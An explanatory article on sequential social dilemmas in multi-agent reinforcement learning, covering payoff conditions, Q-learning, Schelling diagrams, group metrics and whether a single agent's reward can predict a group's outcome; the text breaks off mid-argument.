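# Sequential social dilemmas and emergent conflict in multi-agent reinforcement learning

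## Social dilemmas and agents that learn from reward

In a social dilemma, people who each pursue their own interest end up with a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. Examples include fishing crews that empty a fishery and neighbours who all wait for somebody else to clear the snow. Social scientists have studied these dilemmas since the 1950s, largely through small games with two players and two choices. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, moved the subject into simple video games, where computer programs learn by trial and error how to behave. It introduced the term "sequential social dilemma" for a dilemma that plays out over many steps in such a game. Under some conditions the programs learned to coexist, and under others they learned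 to attack each other, although attacking earned no reward in itself. Working out how far such an outcome could be foreseen from a single program's reward draws on both the game theory of dilemmas and the theory of learning from reward.

### Two players, two choices

The best-known dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues describe in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017). The police hold two suspects in separate cells, with enough evidence to jail each for one year but not to convict either on the main charge. They offer both the same deal. A suspect who testifies against a silent partner goes free, and the partner serves three years; if both testify, both serve two. Each suspect can reason that testifying will shorten their own sentence whatever the partner does, from one year to none if the partner stays silent and from three years to two if the partner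 testifies. So both testify and serve two years, though each would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

Game theorists write this down as a matrix game: a table with a row for each choice of one player, a column for each choice of the other, and both players' payoffs in every cell. The players choose once, neither knowing the other's choice. Staying silent counts as cooperating (C) and testifying as defecting (D). Because the two players are in the same position, four numbers describe the whole table:

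- R, the reward, is what each player gets when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.
- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.

Leibo and his co-authors call the game a social dilemma when these numbers satisfy four conditions, a formulation that they took from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache:

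1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to being the only cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation pays a pair more than taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The third condition ensures that players cannot do better by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating. If R is 3, S is 0 and T is 7, two players who meet repeatedly can take turns defecting and average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they would get from constant cooperation. "Cooperate" would then be the wrong name for C. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, trace the condition to 1965 work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it served to rule out this sort of tacit collusion.

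The fourth condition contains the two motives for defecting. Greed means T > R, so a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. Fear means P > S, so a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, restricts both terms to differences between payoffs. A simple learning program could be greedy or afraid only in that sense.

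Three classic games differ in which of the motives they contain. The payoffs are the ones that Leibo and colleagues print.

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | +1 |

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who race towards each other. Swerving is cooperation. Each driver would rather go straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither gains by deserting a partner who is hunting the stag, but each risks being deserted and left to hunt it alone.

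Some researchers would not call all three games dilemmas. Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002), in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*, require that defecting give the individual a higher payoff whatever the others do, that it always harm the others, and that the harm exceed the gain. With the payoffs in the table, only the Prisoner's Dilemma meets these requirements, because defecting always gives a player 1 more and the other player 3 less. A hunter who abandons the stag gets 3 instead of 4, and a driver who refuses to swerve when the other driver also refuses gets 0 instead of 1. Work on learning agents has mostly kept the looser definition. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) lists its four conditions, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states them for each player separately, so that they also cover players with unequal payoffs.

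### Best response and equilibrium

A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest reward, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, even if the outcome is bad for both.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response whether the other player cooperates (4 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 3. In Chicken, the best response is to do the opposite of the other player. If neither player chooses at random, there are two equilibria, each with a different player giving way, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs. In the Stag Hunt, the best response is to do the same as the other player, so there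 are equilibria in which both hunt the stag and get 4 each, or both catch hares and get 1 each.

### Taking too much and giving too little

Dilemmas among larger groups come in two common forms. In the first, the commons dilemma, each person is tempted to take too much from a shared resource. Kopelman and colleagues give the example of herders on a common pasture, from Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on the tragedy of the commons. Every herder gains by adding sheep, but if all of them do it, they may ruin the grass. Psychologists also class these dilemmas as social traps because the gain is immediate and the damage comes later.

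In a public goods dilemma, each person is tempted to let others provide something that benefits everyone. Suppose four people share a kitchen, and cleaning it takes 2 units of effort from the cleaner but is worth 1 unit to each of the four. Whoever cleans ends up 1 unit worse off, while the household gains 2 units overall. If all four take a turn, each comes out 2 units ahead, and if nobody does, each gets nothing. A flatmate who never cleans while the other three do comes out 3 units ahead. Unlike a shared pasture, which exists before anyone acts and is worn down by overuse, a clean kitchen exists only as long as someone keeps cleaning it.

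### Learning from reward

Equilibrium is a weak predictor of what players will do. Fatima and colleagues point out that when a game has several equilibria, classical game theory doesn't determine which one will arise, and players who expect different ones may reach none of them. Repeating a dilemma creates more equilibria. The theory also assumes that players know the rules, the payoffs and each other's rationality. In addition, people sometimes cooperate where it predicts defection. Because of these problems, researchers turned to models in which players start out ignorant and learn from experience.

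Reinforcement learning is one such model, and it is also a practical way to train software. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment over many time steps. At each step it receives an observation (in a grid game, perhaps the squares in front of it), picks an action (a step to the left or a turn) and receives a reward, a number that the designer has attached to certain events, such as 1 for picking up an apple. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. It tries different actions and over time comes to favour those that led to more reward.

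The agent's policy is the rule, learned in training, by which it picks its next action from what it observes. Its objective is the reward that training pushes it to increase. Since an action can pay off much later, the agent has to weigh rewards over time, and it does this through the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the default in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. At γ = 0.9 it counts for about 0.003 per cent, so an agent with this lower value has almost no incentive to give up anything now for a gain that far off.

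One standard method, Q-learning, works with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The first two terms in the bracket are the reward r just received and the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new situation s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards their sum. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next estimate is also 2 and γ is 0.99, then the sum is 2.98, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 2.098. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes acts at random, because otherwise it might never discover a better action. Leibo and colleagues lowered the share of random actions from 100 per cent at the start of training to 10 per cent. They stored the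 estimates in a neural network called a deep Q-network. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions with high returns more probable.

For a single agent in a finite environment, Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values under certain conditions on the learning rate, according to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023).

### Several learners in one environment

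That proof relies on a model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A Markov game extends the model to several agents. The next state depends on the actions all agents take simultaneously, and each agent has its own reward function, which may also depend on everyone's actions. Usually each agent observes only part of the state. A matrix game is the special case with a single state that both players can see in full. Agents that all have the same reward form a team, while in a zero-sum game the rewards always sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. Social dilemmas fall between these cases, in games that Du and colleagues call mixed-motive.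 For these games they use the term "co-players" instead of "opponents", the usual term in writing on zero-sum games.

A Markov game has no single optimal policy, because each agent's best response depends on the policies of the others (*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, 2026). The simplest way to train agents is to ignore this dependence. An independent learner learns from its own observations and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. It does not reason about how they learn, which Leibo and colleagues describe as a kind of bounded rationality.

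Unlike walls and other fixed parts of an environment, other agents can learn, so an agent's best policy can change during training. Suppose two independent learners play Chicken repeatedly with the payoffs in the table above. While the second player cooperates nine times out of ten, the first earns 3.6 on average by defecting and 2.8 by cooperating, so it learns to defect. If the second player then learns to cooperate only two times in ten, the first earns 0.8 on average by defecting and 1.4 by cooperating. The payoffs are the same, but defecting is no longer the better choice. As the first player adjusts, it changes the second player's situation in turn.

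This is called non-stationarity. An agent's expected return can shift while its own policy and the rules of the environment stay fixed, because other agents have updated their policies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) concludes that the convergence guarantees of single-agent methods therefore no longer hold. Independent learning is still used because it scales without communication or central coordination. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) examines whether it can also reach an approximate equilibrium efficiently in general Markov games. Leibo and colleagues needed a guarantee less, since they wanted to describe what social effects emerge when each agent follows a given learning rule. For that purpose, they regard the shifting environment as a feature of the real world that the model should include.

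### What matrix games leave out

Leibo and colleagues name five features of real dilemmas that a matrix game omits. First, real dilemmas unfold over time, as when herders overgraze a pasture over a season rather than in one move. Second, "cooperate" and "defect" therefore describe policies rather than single actions such as driving one sheep through a gate. An agent has to learn how to carry out a cooperative or selfish policy as well as whether to choose it, a point that Du and colleagues rank as the most important of all. Third, cooperativeness may come in degrees, since a herder can keep two sheep too many, or twenty. Fourth, decisions are only roughly simultaneous, because one player can see what the other is starting to do and respond before it is finished. Fifth, players must decide with partial information about the state of the world and each other's activities. For example, a herder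 at one end of the pasture cannot count the sheep at the other.

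## What makes a shared environment a sequential social dilemma

Leibo and colleagues extended the four inequalities of the matrix game to Markov games by defining the payoffs for whole policies instead of single moves. In their definition, a sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game, a set of policies that count as cooperation and a separate set that count as defection. V(π, π′) is the return an agent can expect, from a given state onwards, if it follows π while its co-player follows π′. For a cooperative policy πC and a defecting policy πD, the four payoffs are R = V(πC, πC), P = V(πD, πD), S = V(πC, πD) and T = V(πD, πC).

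The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one state, these numbers meet the conditions for a social dilemma in a matrix game: R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear). Researchers normally test this from the start of an episode, which is one complete play-through of the game.

An environment is a sequential social dilemma only relative to a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, so researchers have to decide which policies belong in each. Behaviour in a video game seldom divides neatly into the two. In Gathering, two players collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while. Leibo and colleagues measured a policy's aggressiveness as the number of times it fired divided by the time that both players were in the game. They classed policies below a lower threshold as cooperative and policies above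 an upper threshold as defecting. If the thresholds were, for illustration, 2 and 10 shots per 100 steps, a policy that fired 5 shots per 100 steps would belong to neither set. The definition allows this, since the two sets need not cover every possible policy.

### Measuring the payoffs

Nobody can work out V on paper for a game of this complexity, so researchers estimate it by letting trained policies play each other. The resulting table is an empirical payoff matrix. Leibo and colleagues built theirs as follows:

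1. Train agents under different conditions, some likely to produce peaceful policies and some likely to produce aggressive ones.
2. Sort the trained policies into cooperators and defectors.
3. Draw a cooperating and a defecting policy for each of the two players.
4. Match the policies against each other in the game and enter what each player earns in the corresponding cell of the table.
5. Repeat with new draws until the average in each cell settles.
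6. Check the averages against the four inequalities.

Suppose this procedure gave the following averages, in apples per episode. All the numbers are invented.

| R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 8 | 38 | +8 | +4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 30 | 12 | 14 | 38 | +8 | −2 | Chicken |
| 30 | 12 | 8 | 26 | −4 | +4 | Stag Hunt |
| 30 | 12 | 14 | 26 | −4 | −2 | No dilemma |
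| 30 | 12 | 8 | 55 | +25 | +4 | No dilemma |

In the first row, an aggressive player collects 8 more apples than a peaceful one if the co-player is peaceful, and 4 more if the co-player is aggressive. Raising S to 14 removes the second advantage, so a player under attack does better to keep collecting than to fight back, as in Chicken. Lowering T to 26 instead, as might happen if chasing a peaceful player wastes too much time, removes the first advantage and makes the game a Stag Hunt. With both changes, a player has no reason to defect. The last row has both advantages but fails the condition 2R > T + S, since T + S is 63 and 2R is 60.

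Leibo and colleagues found that most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, while their hunting game, Wolfpack, produced all three types. The matrix treats each policy as a single choice made at the start, and it contains only the policies the researchers put into it. An equilibrium of the matrix therefore holds only among those policies, and a policy outside the matrix might do better against them.

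### More than two players

A payoff table for five players with two choices each has 32 cells. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) used a simpler picture for larger groups, the Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling (*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, 1973). One curve, C(k), shows what an agent earns by cooperating when k of its co-players cooperate, and the other, D(k), shows what it earns by defecting in the same situation.

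The definition for N players comes from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In terms of the two curves, it has three conditions:

1. C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0): everyone prefers universal cooperation to being the only cooperator.
3. D(k) > C(k) when few co-players cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

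*SocialJax* (2025), a suite of environments for testing learning agents, applies this definition and uses the same diagrams.

In a simple example, five agents share an orchard that grows only if somebody cleans the water supply. Each cleaner gives 3 units of reward to every agent, including itself, and loses 5. A free-rider earns 3k when k other agents clean. If it cleans too, it earns 3(k + 1) − 5, which is 3k − 2.

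| Co-players who clean | Earned by free-riding, D(k) | Earned by cleaning, C(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 |

An agent that switches to cleaning always loses 2, but the other four gain 3 each, so the group gains 10 overall. Each agent earns 10 if everyone cleans and nothing if nobody does. The only equilibrium is for nobody to clean.

The temptation to free-ride is measured by comparing one agent's payoffs from cleaning and from free-riding while its co-players' behavior stays fixed. In a group with three cleaners, a free-rider earns 9 and a cleaner earns 4. A cleaner who stopped would earn 6, a gain of only 2, because its own work provided 3 of the units it received. If each cleaner provided 6 units instead of 3, free-riders would still earn 5 more than the cleaners in their group, but every agent would gain 1 by cleaning and there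 would be no dilemma.

In this example the free-riding curve lies above the cleaning curve everywhere, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in other dilemmas the curves can cross. If defecting earns more than cooperating only when many others cooperate, as in Chicken, the group has equilibria in which some agents cooperate and others exploit them. If defecting earns more only when few others cooperate, as in the Stag Hunt, universal cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria. The diagram also shows how many agents must cooperate before they earn more than they would if nobody did. When nobody cleans, everyone earns 0. A lone cleaner earns −2, but two cleaners earn 1 each, so the minimum viable coalition is two. Du and colleagues note that dilemmas with a larger minimum generally take more coordination to resolve.

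Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal when defecting is the best choice over a short enough period. In the many-player game Harvest, for example, apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that has lost all its apples never recovers. Stripping a patch brings the most reward over the next few steps, and the damage appears only later.

Their definition has no counterpart to the two-player condition 2R > T + S, so it does not require full cooperation to be best for the group. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use a stricter definition, in which the group's total reward must rise whenever one agent switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others do. With two players, this means 2R > T + S > 2P. The cleaning example meets this condition because each additional cleaner adds 10 to the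 group's total.

Perolat and colleagues measured a diagram in Harvest that would fail this test if not attacking counted as cooperation. They compared policies that used a beam to remove other players with policies that did not. After 3,000 training episodes, attacking earned a player more reward however many others refrained, so the equilibrium was for everyone to attack. However, average reward peaked when seven players refrained and the rest attacked, because removing some players gave the apples time to regrow, and it fell as more players refrained. Perolat and colleagues labelled the two options simply L and R, as Schelling had done.

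### Four measures of a group

Payoff matrices and Schelling diagrams describe the choices that agents face. To describe what a group actually does, Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures, since no single number can track a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. Let N be the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode (no longer the temptation payoff) and Gᵢ the sum of agent i's rewards over the episode, without discounting. For one episode, the measures are:

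- Efficiency = Σᵢ Gᵢ / T, the group's total reward per step.
- Equality = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Gᵢ), which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- Sustainability = Σᵢ tᵢ / N, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i receives a positive reward.
- Peace = (NT − steps lost to time-outs) / T, the average number of agents in play. An agent that spends 25 steps removed from the game adds 25 to the steps lost.

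Perolat and colleagues describe efficiency in words as an average over players, but their formula divides the total by the length of the episode.

In the cleaning example, three cleaners earn 4 each and two free-riders earn 9 each. The total is 30, the differences over all ordered pairs add up to 60, and equality is 1 − 60/300 = 0.8. With one cleaner, equality falls to 0.6. The formula becomes hard to interpret when some agents lose reward. If cleaning reduced an agent's reward by 12, a lone cleaner would have −9, the four others would have 3 each, and equality would be −2.2. Equality is undefined when every agent earns zero.

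Sustainability depends on when rewards arrive, not on how large they are. In an episode of 1,000 steps, agents that collect apples at a steady rate score about 500, whether they collect ten apples or a thousand. If they collect everything evenly over the first 200 steps, they score about 100. Peace falls only when agents are removed from the game, so shots that miss don't affect it. If five agents each spend 100 of the 1,000 steps removed, peace is 4.5 out of a possible 5.

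None of these measures can establish that an environment is a dilemma. Efficiency could be low because agents gain by acting selfishly, or because they have not yet learned to find apples.

### How policies get their labels

Leibo and colleagues' definition uses thresholds on behaviour, but they sorted policies by training conditions when they built the matrices for Gathering. They counted policies as cooperators if they had trained where apples were plentiful and a hit removed a player only briefly, and as defectors if they had trained where apples were scarce and a hit removed a player for longer. The defectors' conditions did produce more aggressive policies, but the difference in training may have had other effects too. An agent trained only with plentiful apples might be bad at finding scarce ones, and its low score against an aggressive co-player would then partly reflect poor foraging.

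Hughes and colleagues instead forced the behaviour by changing the game. In Harvest, they prevented some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, they prevented some agents from cleaning. They gave the others a small reward for the group's success to encourage them to cooperate. These changes make the labels more reliable, but the Cleanup cooperators now have a different objective from purely selfish agents, and the defectors cannot clean even when doing so would increase their own reward. The diagrams therefore show the rewards from each kind of behaviour, but not that selfish learners would discover both.

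With language models, a written instruction can sort agents into cooperators and defectors. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) used GPT-6-Luna agents and changed one item in their instructions. Cooperators were told that they cared about the whole group and would give up some of their own apples for it, while defectors were told only to pursue their own interest. No agent knew the others' roles. Both environments met the conditions for a sequential social dilemma. However, a defector could still choose to clean, and its earnings would still count towards the defectors' curve.

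Some behaviour fits neither label well. An agent that stands still in Gathering never fires, so the beam-use threshold classifies it as a cooperator even if it is just incompetent. A policy of firing only at players who fire first can look peaceful or aggressive, so its score depends on how its co-player behaves. Leaving such policies out can matter, because retaliation is a classic way to make cooperation stable.

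### Unequal agents

*Fairness over Equality*, which applies the four conditions to each player separately, calls a sequential social dilemma asymmetric when at least one of R, P, S and T differs between agents. Its example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one suspect has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. With years in prison as negative payoffs, the two suspects face these numbers:

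| | R | P | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No previous conviction | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Previous conviction | −6 | −7 | −8 | −5 |

If the second suspect betrays the first, the betrayer serves five years and the victim three, so someone comparing only the sentences might mistake the betrayer for the victim. Rescaling each suspect's payoffs so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1 makes the two rows identical (0.67, 0.33, 0 and 1), which shows that both face the same temptation. The paper uses this kind of rescaling to adapt fairness methods to unequal agents.

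In larger groups, averaging all agents into a single pair of curves could obscure such differences, so the paper plots separate curves for each type of agent. In one version of Harvest, five agents received a reward of 0.5 per apple and five received 1.5, and both types earned more by defecting than by cooperating. The written conditions still exclude some mixed cases, because they require both agents to be motivated by greed or both by fear. A pair in which one agent is motivated only by greed and the other only by fear would not qualify, although each has a reason to defect.

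### One program for every player

The definition does not specify who chooses the policies. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), a language model wrote a single Python program that controlled every agent in the game. The program had access to the entire state and each agent's number, so it could give the agents different jobs. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the first model's instructions, feedback and helper functions, tested the resulting programs and kept the changes that improved a fixed score, which was either efficiency or the return of the worst-off agent.

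There were twelve runs, two for each combination of game, program-writing model and score. Eight used Cleanup with ten agents, where each cleaning action lowered an agent's reward by 1 and each apple raised it by 1. Four used Gathering with four agents and efficiency as the only score. The table gives averages across runs.

| Game and program-writing model | Set-up | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off agent's return |
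|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| | Optimised for efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| | Optimised for the worst-off | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| | Optimised for efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| | Optimised for the worst-off | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 2.04 | 0.90 | 412 |
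| | Optimised for efficiency | 2.49 | 0.98 | 582 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0 |
| | Optimised for efficiency | 2.52 | 0.96 | 576 |

When programs in Cleanup were scored on efficiency, the researcher model steered them towards fixed roles, with some agents cleaning permanently. When they were scored on the worst-off agent's return, it added an explicit fairness mechanism in all four runs. Three used a rota for cleaning duty, and in the fourth all agents switched between cleaning and eating together, depending on the level of waste. No efficiency run contained such a mechanism. The researcher model's instructions suggested assigning roles but did not mention a rota. Fairness reduced efficiency by about 1 per cent with Gemini and about 18 per cent with Sonnet. In Gathering, where no agent has to do unrewarded work, optimising for efficiency was enough to produce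 nearly equal returns.

Gallego also tried a much smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, with one run per condition. In its original Cleanup program, every agent cleaned constantly and none ate. Each agent lost the same 1,000, so equality was a perfect 1. Optimising for the worst-off agent raised efficiency to 1.71, while optimising for efficiency itself brought it to only 0.87. With so few runs, and the same researcher model in all of them, these comparisons are suggestive at best.

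Gallego describes the cooperation in these experiments as "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality". In the five-agent cleaning example, a program that chose for everyone would make all five clean, because the total would be 50 instead of 0, even though a loss of 2 deters each agent from cleaning when it chooses for itself. Cleanup still rewards free-riding, but the agents are not free to pursue those rewards. If they were, the arrangement would be unstable. In the efficiency runs, the worst-off agent lost an average of about 200 over an episode, which it could have avoided by standing still, as long as nobody fired at it. A rota is fairer, but an agent that skipped its own shift would avoid the loss from cleaning while the others kept the apples growing.

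## What it means to predict a group's behaviour from one agent's objective

An agent in Cleanup that earns reward only from apples does best when it skips cleaning the river while the others keep cleaning. Forecasting that a whole group of such agents will leave the river dirty and go without apples depends not only on the agent's reward but also on how the river works, what the other agents do, and whether any of them learns well enough to discover the advantage of not cleaning. A claim that some outcome "follows from the incentives" can therefore mean several things, depending on how much of this the forecaster has to know.

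### Four levels of prediction

A forecast about a group can draw on four bodies of information, each larger than the one before:

1. One agent's objective alone, such as 1 unit of reward per apple.
2. That objective plus the environment, with the co-players' behaviour held fixed.
3. The whole game with everyone's objectives, where all the agents are free to respond to one another.
4. The game plus the learning process, which includes the algorithm, the size of the neural network, the policies that agents start with and the random choices they make in training.

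The scheme is a home-made device for sorting the experiments, not a standard classification.

The objective alone (level 1) is too little to predict even what a solitary agent will do. An agent that earns 1 per apple learns to walk north in an orchard where the apples grow to the north, and south in one where they grow to the south. The objective ranks the possible results, but the environment determines which actions lead to them. Even people who expect a great deal from reward seem to accept this. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence, such as knowledge, learning and perception. McGill University's course slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title.

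Level 2 is the fair test of what a single agent's objective can predict. With the co-players' behaviour fixed, they are part of the environment, and the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem with a highest achievable return. Level 3 also uses the other agents' objectives, so a level 3 forecast may be good, but it is based on the whole game rather than on one agent's objective.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. Some bad outcomes of this kind are still easy to predict from one agent's objective. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither suspect is aiming for two years each, but testifying is always the best response, so a forecaster can assume anything about one suspect's behaviour and still predict that the other will testify.

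This convenience tends to disappear over many steps. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4), constant defection earns 40 against a co-player that always cooperates, and constant cooperation earns 30. Against a co-player that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, constant defection earns only 13, while constant cooperation still earns 30. The objective and the rules are the same in both cases, but the better policy is different, so the forecaster now has to know which co-player the agent faces.

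### The argument from objectives to outcomes

Somebody who believes that objectives are enough might argue as follows:

- Premise 1: Training makes an agent pursue its objective.
- Premise 2: The objective and the environment fix what the agent will do.
- Premise 3: The group outcome follows from what each agent does.
- Conclusion: In a known environment, to know each agent's objective is to know the outcome.

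Premise 1 can fail because learning is imperfect. Suppose that hitting a rival with a beam brings an agent 5 extra apples, and that stopping to aim loses it 1 apple. Firing then gains apples on average if more than one shot in five hits. An untrained agent that hits once in twenty shots loses an average of 0.75 apples per shot, so it may learn to stop firing before it has learned to aim. If it had practised until half its shots hit, it would have gained an average of 1.5 apples per shot. An observer might wrongly conclude that the agent is peaceful because its objective favours peace, when it just never learned to aim well enough to gain from attacking.

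Leibo and colleagues stress that cooperation may be much easier to learn than defection, or much harder. This is one reason for having a fourth level. Gathering and Wolfpack can both have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet larger networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The hypothesis of Silver and colleagues doesn't justify the premise, because it concerns what maximising reward can produce, and a given training run may stop well short of the maximum.

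The difficulty for Premise 2 is that each agent's best action depends on what its co-players do. Two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road, and each gets 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they don't. This is the simplest coordination game in *Convention for One* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of conventions. If the other driver keeps left with probability p, keeping left earns p on average and keeping right earns 1 − p, so left is better when p is above one half and right is better when it is below. Someone could know both drivers' objectives and everything about the road and still be unable to predict which side either will take.

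Even for a single agent, knowing the objective may not be enough to predict behaviour. *Convention for One* describes a man, Ryan, who feeds his chickens every day and can enter the coop by the front door or the back. In winter it is easier to keep using the same door, because the snow on that path is already trampled. He settles on the front, but the back would have worked equally well. Similarly, if a learning agent has two equally good routes to an apple tree, its objective and environment determine how much reward it can get, but not which route it will take. This rarely matters when the agent is alone, since both routes yield the same reward, but it can matter a great deal when there are several agents, because the others must adapt to each agent's arbitrary habits.

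Premise 3 is true if "what each agent does" means the full record of its actions, since everyone's actions together determine the outcome. But level 2 supplies only a rule for responding, such as "keep to whichever side the other driver keeps to". Two drivers who both follow this rule can both be on the left or both on the right. So we can know exactly how each agent would respond to the others without knowing the group outcome.

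### Equilibrium selection

The drivers' game has two equilibria in which neither driver acts at random. In a third, each picks a side by tossing a coin, and they match half the time. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 account of convention on situations of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem that perpetuates itself because nobody has reason to deviate while others conform. Canada had both solutions at once. Marginal Revolution's *Switching conventions* (2004) reports that Quebec and Ontario originally drove on the right and the rest of the country on the left. Drivers in Ontario presumably wanted the same thing as drivers in British Columbia.

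Equilibrium selection is the problem of predicting which of a game's equilibria will occur. John Nash derived his idea of equilibrium partly from the principle that "a rational prediction should be unique", and van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, asks how it can be unique when a game has several equilibria. The most ambitious answer is the general theory that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988. Two of its criteria are payoff dominance and risk dominance. In a game with two players and two choices, an equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives both players more than the other equilibrium does. When the players are in the same position, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its choice is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice.

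In the Stag Hunt with the earlier payoffs (R = 4, P = 1, S = 0, T = 3), hunting the stag together is the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, because against a partner who is equally likely to do either, hunting the stag averages (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and catching hares averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2. If T rises to 3.5, catching hares averages 2.25 and becomes risk-dominant, while hunting the stag remains payoff-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi later gave priority to risk dominance. Van Damme concludes that the requirements for a convincing equilibrium can easily conflict, and that the search for a universal solution may well continue.

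People don't reliably follow the theory even when its criteria agree. In an experiment with a two-player, two-choice game, *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* found that only half the subjects chose the action from the equilibrium that was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

Other researchers use a model of learning or evolution to determine which equilibrium a population reaches. Hofbauer, in *Equilibrium Selection*, calls the choice of one best equilibrium an "old dream" of Harsanyi and Selten and sets out such dynamic approaches. The original Stag Hunt is an example. In a large population where a share p hunts the stag, stag hunters average 4p and hare catchers average 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. The two are equal at p = 0.5. If hunters gradually switch to whatever has been earning more, a population that starts with 60 per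 cent stag hunters ends up with only stag hunters, and one that starts with 40 per cent ends up with none, although both have the same objectives and play the same game. This is a respectable prediction, but it requires knowing the starting behaviour and the rule for switching, which puts it at level 4.

### Co-players as part of the environment

A defender of the argument has a good reply to much of this. To an independent learner, co-players are part of the environment. If so, "the objective and the environment" in premise 2 already includes them. Behaviour's dependence on co-players is then no more of an objection than its dependence on where the apples grow.

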